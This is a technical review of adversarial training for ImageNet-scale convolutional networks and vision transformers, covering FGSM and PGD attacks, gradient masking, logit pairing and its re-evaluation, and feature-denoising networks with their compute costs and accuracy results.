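# Adversarial training recipes for ImageNet-scale convolutional networks and vision transformers

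## Adversarial training, the ImageNet setting and its cost

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering. The trainer slightly alters each photograph in whatever way most increases the neural network's error, then trains the network on the altered version. Researchers developed the method on small images, chiefly those of CIFAR-10, which are 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet, the collection of more than a million photographs that the field uses to compare classifiers, proved much harder. It required far more computation, and a recipe that worked for one kind of network could fail on another. This report covers convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and relate the patches to one another.

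### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a photograph that would make AlexNet, an early convolutional network for ImageNet, assign it to a class of their choosing. One figure shows photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly but labelled as ostriches after changes that a viewer can hardly see. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one model.

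Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than perturbations designed to fool it. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were barely readable, a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations much too small to hide the digits reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a network. Suppose a unit in the network adds up *n* pixel values, multiplied by weights with an average magnitude of *m*. An attacker who shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε*mn*. This effect grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large for a photograph even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random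 noise mostly cancels out in the same sum.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that later recipes build on. For a training set of *N* images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, δ its perturbation and θ the network's weights; the subscript *i* numbers the images. The loss *L* is large when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. The inner problem, the maximisation, is the attack, which keeps the weights fixed and finds the allowed perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is the training, which changes the weights to reduce the average of these worst-case losses over the data. If that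 average were almost zero, no allowed perturbation would fool the network.

The threat model is the set S of allowed changes to an image. It is usually an l-infinity limit, which stops any pixel value from changing by more than a radius ε. Image files store each colour value as an integer from 0 to 255, so a radius of 4/255 lets every value move up to four steps up or down at once. An l2 limit bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an l1 limit bounds the sum of the absolute changes. Both let an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the field's public leaderboard, sets the l-infinity radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers choose such radii so that the correct label should stay the same.

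Attackers also differ in what they know and what they want. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients through the network, while a black-box attacker has only partial information, such as the network's outputs. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet because confusing a German shepherd with a Doberman may not mean much. They added that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against, so an early ImageNet result may look surprisingly good because the attacks were targeted.

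### One step or several

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value the full distance ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient each time:

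$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

Π is the projection that returns the image to the allowed set after each step. For an l-infinity limit, this means clipping each value to within ε of its original. PGD-*k* denotes *k* such steps, usually from a random starting point inside the set.

Take a single pixel value of 120 and a radius of 4/255. Whatever the attack does, the value has to end up between 116 and 124. A common default for the step size, which *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) used for its multi-step runs, is 2.5 times the radius divided by the number of steps; for two steps that makes 5. Suppose the random start puts the value at 121 and the gradient there is positive. Step one adds 5, giving 126, and the projection pulls the value back to 124. By now every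 other pixel has moved too, and the new gradient for this one may well be negative. Step two subtracts 5 and gives 119, which lies inside the limits, so there it stays. FGSM would have gone from 120 to 124 on the strength of the first gradient and stopped. (Implementations also keep values between 0 and 255, so a pixel at 253 can rise by only 2.)

If the loss were linear around each image, the signs of its gradient would never change and FGSM would already find the worst case. The extra steps matter more when the loss is more curved.

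Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD solves the inner problem by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven steps of size 2 at radius 8 (on the 255 scale), classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Networks they trained on FGSM examples at large radii showed no resistance to PGD. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) still treats PGD training as the reference point and its inner loop as a substantial computational burden.

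The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, which complicates the outer problem. Danskin's theorem allows the trainer to ignore this dependence for smooth functions, because the weight gradient at the exact worst case still gives a valid descent direction for the whole objective. The theorem does not strictly apply to real networks, since they are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds the worst case only approximately. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

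### ImageNet beside CIFAR-10

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means ImageNet-1K, the subset used in a yearly recognition contest. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe collecting photographs from Flickr and other search engines, having crowd workers check the labels, and giving each image one correct label out of 1,000. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) gives the split as 1,281,167 training, 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes. The CIFAR-10 figures below, except those in the last two rows, come from Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.

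| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Images for evaluation | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Usual input size | 32×32, 3 colours | 224×224, 3 colours |
| Numbers per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Usual l-infinity radius | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Greatest l2 length at that radius | about 1.7 | about 6.1 |

The last row follows from the two above it. If all *n* values in an image move by the full ε, the change has length ε√*n*. That is 4/255 times 388, or about 6.1, for ImageNet, and 8/255 times 55.4, or about 1.7, for CIFAR-10. So the ImageNet perturbation can be three and a half times as long, even at half the radius. The argument about sums of pixels also implies a stronger attack on ImageNet. With weights of equal size, 49 times as many inputs at half the radius would give an attacker about 25 times the effect on a single unit. This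 figure is too high, since networks with more inputs tend to have smaller weights. A bigger image is also longer as a vector, and 4/255 is still the smaller disturbance relative to the image. But Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) point out in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that higher resolution makes an attack stronger at a fixed radius.

The arithmetic also shows why robustness in one norm is weak evidence of robustness in another. Singh and colleagues test their networks with l2 attacks of radius 2. An l-infinity perturbation of 4/255 can have an l2 norm three times that large, while an l2 attack can concentrate its whole perturbation on a handful of pixels and change them by far more than 4/255, so neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other.

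### The networks

Researchers at Microsoft introduced ResNet, the standard convolutional network, in 2015. Each block computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which reaches the output through a shortcut connection. These shortcuts make very deep networks trainable. The image shrinks in stages from 224 pixels across to a 7 by 7 grid, while the number of channels, or feature maps, grows. ResNet-50 has 50 layers with weights, and a Wide ResNet has more channels in its blocks. Both use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with statistics from the current batch, and the ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero and so has a kink at zero.

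The vision transformer (ViT), introduced by Google in 2020, starts with a layer called the patch stem, which cuts the image into separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector, or token. A 224-pixel image produces 196 tokens, which then pass through a stack of identical blocks. In each block, self-attention adds to each token a weighted mixture of all the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. The grid of tokens stays the same size throughout, which is called an isotropic design. Letters indicate the size of the model, as in ViT-S (small) and ViT-B (base).

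Swin, a transformer from Microsoft, restores the stages of a convolutional network. It starts with much smaller patches, 4 by 4 pixels, and merges neighbouring tokens between stages. Attention runs only inside small windows, which limits the computation needed for large images. The windows shift by half their width from one block to the next, so information can still pass between them.

XCiT computes attention between channels rather than tokens, so the compute needed for attention grows linearly with the number of tokens. In a ViT it grows quadratically, because each token attends to every other. Small convolutions in each XCiT block then pass information between neighbouring patches. XCiT also replaces the plain ViT's patch stem with a series of convolutions.

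ConvNeXt, which Meta released in 2022, is a ResNet rebuilt with ideas from Swin, but without attention. It has Swin's 4-by-4 patch stem, large filters that each work on a single channel, layer normalisation (which uses no batch statistics) and the smooth GELU activation in place of ReLU. Singh and colleagues chose ViT and ConvNeXt as the attention-only and convolution-only extremes of modern design.

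### What the attack costs

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per image to compute the loss and the gradient for the weights. PGD training first perturbs the image in *k* steps, each of which needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and so another forward and backward pass through the whole network. One last forward and backward pass, on the perturbed image, updates the weights. The total is *k* + 1 forward-backward passes per image, the figure that Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) likewise counts an epoch of single-step training, one round through the dataset, as two standard epochs.

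A whole run therefore takes roughly the number of epochs times (*k* + 1) training passes. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists epochs and attack steps for several ImageNet runs, and the last two columns of the table apply this rule to four of them.

| Run | Epochs | Attack steps | Training passes | Multiple of a standard run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90 | 0 | 90 | 1 |
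| XCiT-S12 | 110 | 1 | 220 | 2.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 100 | 3 | 400 | 4.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 300 | 2 | 900 | 10 |
| Swin-B | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 13.3 |

In the Swin-B run, the attack multiplies training compute by 4 and the longer schedule multiplies it by another 3.3, for a total of about 13. Swin's ordinary recipe already lasts 300 epochs, so adversarial training takes about four times as much compute as training a Swin the usual way.

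The rule slightly overstates the time the attack adds. Shafahi and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD. The ratio is 6.9, whereas under the rule it would be 8, probably because the attack steps need gradients only for the pixels and the software can skip computing them for the weights. The rule also leaves out the extra computation that larger networks need. A pass through Swin-B, for example, takes nearly four times the arithmetic of one through ResNet-50.

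The size of ImageNet adds to the computation. One epoch contains about 1,250 times as many pixel values as an epoch of CIFAR-10. The first PGD training at this scale, in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), ran on 53 machines in parallel, and another early run used 128 high-end graphics processors, according to Shafahi and colleagues. Most university groups did not have that much hardware.

### Measuring the result

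Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might cause more errors, and a badly tuned attack makes the network look more robust than it is.

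*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks designed to remove the need for tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps, halve them when the loss stops rising often enough, and resume from the best point so far. One maximises the usual cross-entropy loss. The other targets nine likely wrong classes in turn, using a loss that depends on ratios between the network's output scores. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses random changes and needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

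Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than ten points for 13 networks. For the one ImageNet network they tested at 4/255, they measured 27.6%, compared with the reported 33.4%.

Some of the largest drops came from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients give an attack no useful direction, so the network appears robust even though perturbations within the radius can still fool it. One CIFAR-10 network in the sample had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. PGD with cross-entropy reduced this only to 79.7%, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%. The network's output scores were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the scores by a constant, which does not change the network's decisions, made PGD effective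 again.

Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of gradient masking, including a single-step attack that beats a multi-step one and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Masking can arise unintentionally. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that when FGSM replaces the inner maximisation, the objective has two kinds of solution. The network may resist all allowed perturbations, or its loss may curve so sharply around each image that FGSM can no longer find the harmful ones. They found the second kind in Inception networks trained on ImageNet.

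## Single-step adversarial training of Inception networks and the failure of logit pairing

Researchers first applied adversarial training to ImageNet in 2016, having previously tested defences only on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used single-step attacks to perturb the training images for Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google whose blocks apply filters of several sizes side by side. The trained network seemed almost fully robust when tested with single-step attacks, but attacks with more steps still fooled it.

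### The first ImageNet recipe

Training ran on 50 machines, each handling 32 images at a time. In every batch of 32, Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 images with adversarial versions computed from the network's current weights and left the other 16 clean. The loss weighted the two halves differently:

$$\text{Loss}=\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{clean}}L(x_i,y_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{adv}}L(x_i^{\text{adv}},y_i)\right)$$

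Here *m* is the batch size (32), *k* the number of adversarial images (16) and λ the weight of each adversarial image relative to a clean one (0.3). With these values, adversarial images make up half of the batch but only about 23% of the total weight in the loss. Each batch mixes clean and adversarial images because this was found to be important for batch normalisation. Filling the batch entirely with adversarial images lowered clean accuracy from 77.6% to 76.3% and hardly changed accuracy on perturbed images.

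Networks trained at a single radius became robust only at that radius, so the researchers also varied the radius, drawing a new one for each image between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, with small values more likely. For convenience, they trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 of about 150,000 iterations, so that many experiments could share one starting point. Delaying adversarial training longer, by up to 40,000 iterations, lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by as much as four percentage points.

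### Label leaking

FGSM was the obvious attack to train on, but a network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones. It classified 88.7% of photographs perturbed by FGSM at radius 8 correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean photographs.

Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, then turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern of plus and minus ε. They believe the network learns to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. Nobody had noticed label leaking on MNIST, where an earlier adversarially trained network leaked only 79 labels in 10,000 test images.

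Their remedy was an attack that never uses the correct label. It steps towards the class that the network itself considers least likely, *y*<sub>LL</sub>:

$$x'=x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_{LL})\right)$$

With this attack in both training and testing, accuracy at radius 8 was 73.4%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%, as it should be. A random target class worked about as well. Running FGSM with the label the network predicts also avoids the leak. They recommended this for testing, but it worked poorly for training. Under FGSM at radius 16, a network trained that way reached 40.0% accuracy, compared with 36.7% with no adversarial training and 72.2% with the least-likely-class method.

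### One step against many

The table gives the main results. The iterative attack repeats the least-likely-class step with a step size of 1, up to 20 times at the largest radius.

| Attack and training | Clean | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 | Radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack, ordinary training | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Single-step attack, adversarial training | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
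| Iterative attack, ordinary training | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative attack, adversarial training | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training more than doubled accuracy against single-step attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point, but it gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks. In hindsight, the single-step results already look suspicious, because measured accuracy stayed flat or rose slightly as the attack radius grew. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, since an attacker allowed a radius of 16 can still use a perturbation of size 2. The single-step attack was therefore missing more damaging perturbations within its allowed radius.

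Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, lowered clean accuracy and did not make the networks robust, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Wider networks helped somewhat. With twice the usual number of filters, accuracy under single-step attacks came close to clean accuracy, but accuracy under iterative attacks stayed well below clean accuracy in every network they trained.

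Adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one network also fools another. Between two copies of Inception v3 trained from different starting weights, 56% to 58% of successful FGSM examples transferred at radius 16, but only 13% to 15% of the iterative least-likely-class examples did. This was somewhat reassuring, because an attacker without the weights would have to rely mostly on single-step perturbations, which the adversarially trained network seemed to resist.

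### Gradient masking, measured

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that it did not resist them. They examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 and an Inception ResNet v2 (the same family with shortcut connections) trained the same way. Training had led both to the masked solution described earlier, in which the loss surface curves sharply around each image.

They measured how much the loss surface bends on 1,000 test images. On an ordinary Inception v3, the single-step attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach, and after adversarial training this fell to 7%. The cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, already low at 0.13 in the ordinary network, fell to almost zero (0.02). The adversarially trained network's gradients were on average larger than the ordinary network's, which rules out a flat loss surface, the other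 condition that would make gradients useless to the attack.

If the sharp bends lie only very close to the image, an attacker can step past them. Tramèr and colleagues therefore moved every pixel value by half the radius in a random direction, computed the gradient there, and used the other half of the radius for an ordinary single step. This attack still needs only one gradient. At a radius of 16/256, the adversarially trained Inception v3 had 73.4% accuracy under the plain single step and 35.2% under the randomised one. For this network, the randomised attack was also stronger than one that took two gradient steps, which left accuracy at 41.7%.

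Tests with transferred perturbations led to the same conclusion. Single-step examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 reduced the trained network's accuracy to 63.7%, ten points below its accuracy on single-step examples computed from its own weights. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern, in which an attacker with less knowledge of the network does better, as a warning sign of gradient masking. Perturbations computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. They caused Inception v4 to err on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from an ordinary Inception v3. Training had weakened the attack itself, which accounted for most of the apparent robustness.

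Researchers now call a sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under multi-step attacks dropping to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply, and lists random starting points among the later remedies. A random step did not look like a remedy in 2017, when Tramèr and colleagues trained a small MNIST network on their randomised attack. The network withstood more than 90% of those perturbations but kept only 18.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

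### Borrowed perturbations

Their own fix, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from a few networks that have already been trained, such as an ordinary Inception v3 and a ResNet-50. The source of the single-step perturbations switches from batch to batch between the network in training and one of these fixed networks. Because the fixed networks' weights never change, training cannot spoil their gradients, and the new network can lower its loss on their perturbations only by classifying the perturbed images correctly. The method also saves some computation, because the fixed networks' perturbations can be computed in advance. But training converged more slowly, after 280 epochs for Inception v3 compared with 187 for the earlier recipe, partly because of smaller batches.

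The next table shows accuracies, converted from the error rates that Tramèr and colleagues reported. The last column gives the accuracy under the worst of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean | White-box single step | Worst black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| Inception v3, single-step | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
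| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 80.4% | 49.3% | 55.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, single-step | 80.2% | 78.6% | 65.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble | 79.8% | 74.0% | 73.0% |

Training the larger network on perturbations from other networks raised its black-box accuracy by 7.5 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.4 points. Adding a third fixed network helped Inception v3 little, which suggests that having an independent source of perturbations matters more than having many. Gradient masking also decreased, and the single-step attack again reached 13% to 18% of the attainable loss on the Inception v3 networks.

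None of this protected the networks from an attacker who had access to the weights. Iterative white-box attacks and randomised single-step attacks succeeded about as often as before. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* later reported a white-box accuracy of 1.3% for ensemble adversarial training, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

It did well for a while as a black-box defence. The Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a competition at the NIPS 2017 conference, and most of the final entries built on it. However, these defences were less robust than their average scores suggested. The eventual winner scored 95.3% on average over all attacks but only 11.8% against some of them.

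### Logit pairing

By early 2018, Athalye and colleagues had examined nine new defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on gradient masking, and broken six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD had survived, but nobody had shown that it worked on ImageNet. *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, aimed to show that it did and to improve on it.

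Their addition concerns the logits, the scores a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. Ordinary adversarial training asks the network to give a photograph and its perturbed copy the same label. Nothing in it indicates that the copy is closer to that particular photograph than to any other picture of the same class. Logit pairing adds a penalty when the two sets of scores differ:

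$$J(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\left(f(x_i),\,f(\tilde{x}_i)\right)$$

*J* is the usual loss on a batch of clean and adversarial images, *f* gives the logits, x̃ is the perturbed copy of *x*, *D* is an l2 loss on the difference between their logits, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty was meant to make the network rely on features that survive the perturbation, such as the position of a cat's ears.

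Kannan and colleagues reported that an Inception v3 trained with the logit pairing penalty reached 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack at a radius of 16/255, compared with 3.9% for the same multi-step training without the penalty. A ResNet-101 reached 30.2%. Clean accuracy fell to 72%. The accuracies under attack were the lowest over a suite of eight attacks, but all eight were targeted and none took more than ten steps.

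### The re-evaluation

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network that the inventors had released. Using the inventors' test code, they found that accuracy dropped substantially when they raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it stopped making progress, for at most 1,000 steps. Under the same kind of targeted attack at 16/255, the network classified 0.6% of images correctly, compared with the claimed 27.9%. The attack produced the chosen target class 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

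The first test overstated the network's robustness because it used too few steps. Ten steps of 2/255 add up to 20/255, which is enough to move a pixel to the limit but leaves little room for steps wasted when the gradient keeps changing direction. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes made it bumpier and lower close to the image. On almost every image they examined, PGD still succeeded but needed more steps than on an undefended network.

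The figures of 27.9% and 0.6% overstate the contrast in one respect, because they come from different networks. The inventors of logit pairing acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from models they had not released. According to the notes for the attack code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the broken network was a ResNet-50 for 64 by 64 pixel images. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, added that this network had learned its labels from clean examples only, whereas the inventors mainly recommended adding pairing to mixed PGD training.

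Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested more variants. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset, another released model's accuracy fell from 31.8% under ten-step PGD to 10.0% under 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% when the attack could restart from 100 random points. Adding pairing to mixed adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. Adding it to training on adversarial images alone raised that accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Two variants that need no adversarial images, which the inventors had presented as defences requiring almost no extra computation, turned out to rely on gradient masking. On MNIST, the accuracy of one of them fell from 70.6% to 5.0%.

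*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) reports that the logit pairing penalty made predictions much steadier under noise, blur and weather effects, even though it had been bypassed as a defense against adversarial attacks.

### What went wrong on full ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, addressed the question of the unreleased networks by training logit-paired networks on full ImageNet themselves. With the published settings, their ResNet-101 reached 38.1% accuracy under ten-step PGD, higher than originally claimed. The same network's accuracy fell to 2.1% under 2,000 steps. This is the clearest evidence against the original test, because only the length of the attack changed.

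They then changed the settings one at a time. Changing the optimiser, the learning rate or the number of processors made little difference, as did switching to the deeper ResNet-152. Training with 30 attack steps per image instead of ten raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack from 3.3% to 23.0%. Training with logit pairing could therefore produce some real robustness, but the pairing penalty contributed little of it, since the same network without pairing reached 20.9%.

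Xie and Yuille got a far larger improvement from the simpler change of training on adversarial images alone, which raised accuracy under the 2,000-step attack to 39.2%. When training used only five attack steps per image, this recipe lost 3.3 points, while the mixed recipes lost nearly all their robustness. Kurakin and colleagues and Kannan and colleagues had both deliberately kept clean images in the batch, Kurakin's group with batch normalisation in mind. Xie and Yuille traced the harm to the batch normalisation layer, because clean and adversarial images produce different activation statistics and a single set of averages fits neither. Keeping separate statistics for the two kinds of image raised the mixed recipe's accuracy to 38.3%. The problem did not appear at a radius of 8, so it matters less for networks trained at today's 4/255.

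The targeted 16/255 test remained in use after logit pairing failed. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) used it to evaluate their own networks in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, but ran the attack for up to 2,000 steps. Accuracies from this test cannot be compared with today's untargeted results at 4/255, or converted into them by a formula. The radius is four times as large, which makes the defender's task harder, but the randomly chosen target makes it easier, because the attacker must make the network label a teapot as, say, a tractor, whereas any wrong label counts as a success in an untargeted attack.

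## Feature-denoising networks and the first large multi-step runs

In late 2018 a team from Johns Hopkins University and Facebook AI Research trained ImageNet networks that kept about 40% accuracy under an attack of 2,000 steps. Logit pairing, with its published settings, kept about 2%. Xie and colleagues trained with 30 attack steps per image, compared with ten for logit pairing, and most of the gain came from this training. They also added the blocks that gave the paper its title, which filter noise out of the network's internal features.

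According to Facebook AI's *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness*, a practical motive for the work is that people alter policy-violating images to evade the company's detection tools.

### Noise in the feature maps

A feature map is the grid of values that one channel of a network produces, with high values where the channel responds to something in the image. Xie and colleagues compared the feature maps that a ResNet-50 trained on clean images produces for photographs and their perturbed copies. In one example, the attack causes the network to label a digital clock as a space heater. A map from the middle of the network is active mainly on the meaningful parts of the clean photograph, but the same map is also active across irrelevant regions of the perturbed copy.

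The radius, here 16/255, limits the change to the pixels but not to the activations inside the network. The disturbance grows from layer to layer, and the spurious activations can eventually outweigh the real ones.

The evidence for this is a set of pictures. Xie and colleagues found the noise hard to measure because adding a block and retraining changes the scale of all the features, making networks difficult to compare. The pictures also don't establish the direction of cause. Any perturbation that changes the network's answer must change its features somewhere, so the maps should show some noise whether or not filtering it would help.

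### The denoising block

The block filters the features at some point in the network, passes the result through a small convolution and adds it back to the original features. Xie and colleagues put four such blocks in a ResNet, one at the end of each stage, and trained them together with the rest of the network.

Their best filter was non-local means, a method from image processing. It replaces the features at each location with a weighted average over all locations:

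$$y_i=\frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)}\sum_{j\in\mathcal{L}}f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the list of channel values at location *i*, L is the set of all locations, *f* is the weight that location *j* receives, and C normalises the result. Locations with similar features receive more weight. In the Gaussian version,

$$f(x_i,x_j)=\exp\left(\frac{\theta(x_i)^{T}\phi(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where θ and φ are learned transformations of the features, *d* is the number of channels and C is the sum of the weights. A transformer's self-attention computes its weights in the same way, but it averages a learned transformation of the features, whereas this filter averages the features themselves. A simpler version uses the plain dot product of *x<sub>i</sub>* and *x<sub>j</sub>* as the weight and divides by the number of locations. It has no learned parameters and did almost as well.

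The other three filters use only a small neighbourhood, such as 3 by 3 locations. A bilateral filter applies the same formula to those nine locations, a mean filter weights them equally, and a median filter takes the middle value in each channel. Suppose a spurious activation of 9 sits among eight zeros. The mean filter lowers it to 1 but also raises its neighbours to 1, while the median filter removes it.

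Filtering would also remove small but real details, so the block adds the filtered features to the original ones instead of replacing them. Before the addition, a 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each location, and its learned weights set the balance between removing noise and keeping signal. Removing this convolution lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, below that of a network with no blocks. The training loss did not decrease without the shortcut that carries the original features.

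### Thirty attack steps on 128 processors

Every training image was adversarial. PGD took 30 steps of size 1/255 towards a randomly chosen wrong class, within a radius of 16/255. It started from the clean images in 20% of batches and from random points within that radius in the rest.

Training lasted 110 epochs, with tenfold cuts in the learning rate after epochs 35, 70 and 95. Each of the 128 Nvidia V100 processors handled 32 images, for a batch of 4,096. Training took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and about 52 for a ResNet-152. The ResNet-152 used some 6,700 processor-hours, equivalent to nine months on a single V100. The 110 epochs amount to 3,410 training passes, 38 times as many as a standard 90-epoch run and nearly three times as many as the later 300-epoch run of Swin-B.

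### What the blocks added

The plain ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues trained reached 52.5% accuracy under ten steps of the targeted 16/255 attack, compared with the 27.9% claimed for logit pairing. Adding four denoising blocks raised this to 55.7%. Training and a larger network thus account for nearly 25 points of the improvement, and the blocks for about three. Under 2,000 steps, the plain network kept 39.2% accuracy and the denoising network 42.6%. The last thousand steps made little difference to either.

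The blocks also add parameters, so part of their gain might come from extra capacity. To check this, Xie and colleagues trained one network with "null" blocks, which keep the 1×1 convolution and the shortcut but filter nothing, and another with four additional standard residual blocks. Under attacks of up to 100 steps, every kind of filter, including the plain mean filter, beat both networks. In training on clean images only, adding the blocks changed a ResNet-152's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. The filtering itself therefore seems to have helped, but only against attacks.

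Two outside groups soon examined the released networks. One of them, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), compared eight ImageNet models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and found the denoising network the most accurate under white-box attack. They attributed this to its PGD training. Their comparison could not isolate the effect of the denoising blocks because it included no plain ResNet trained the same way.

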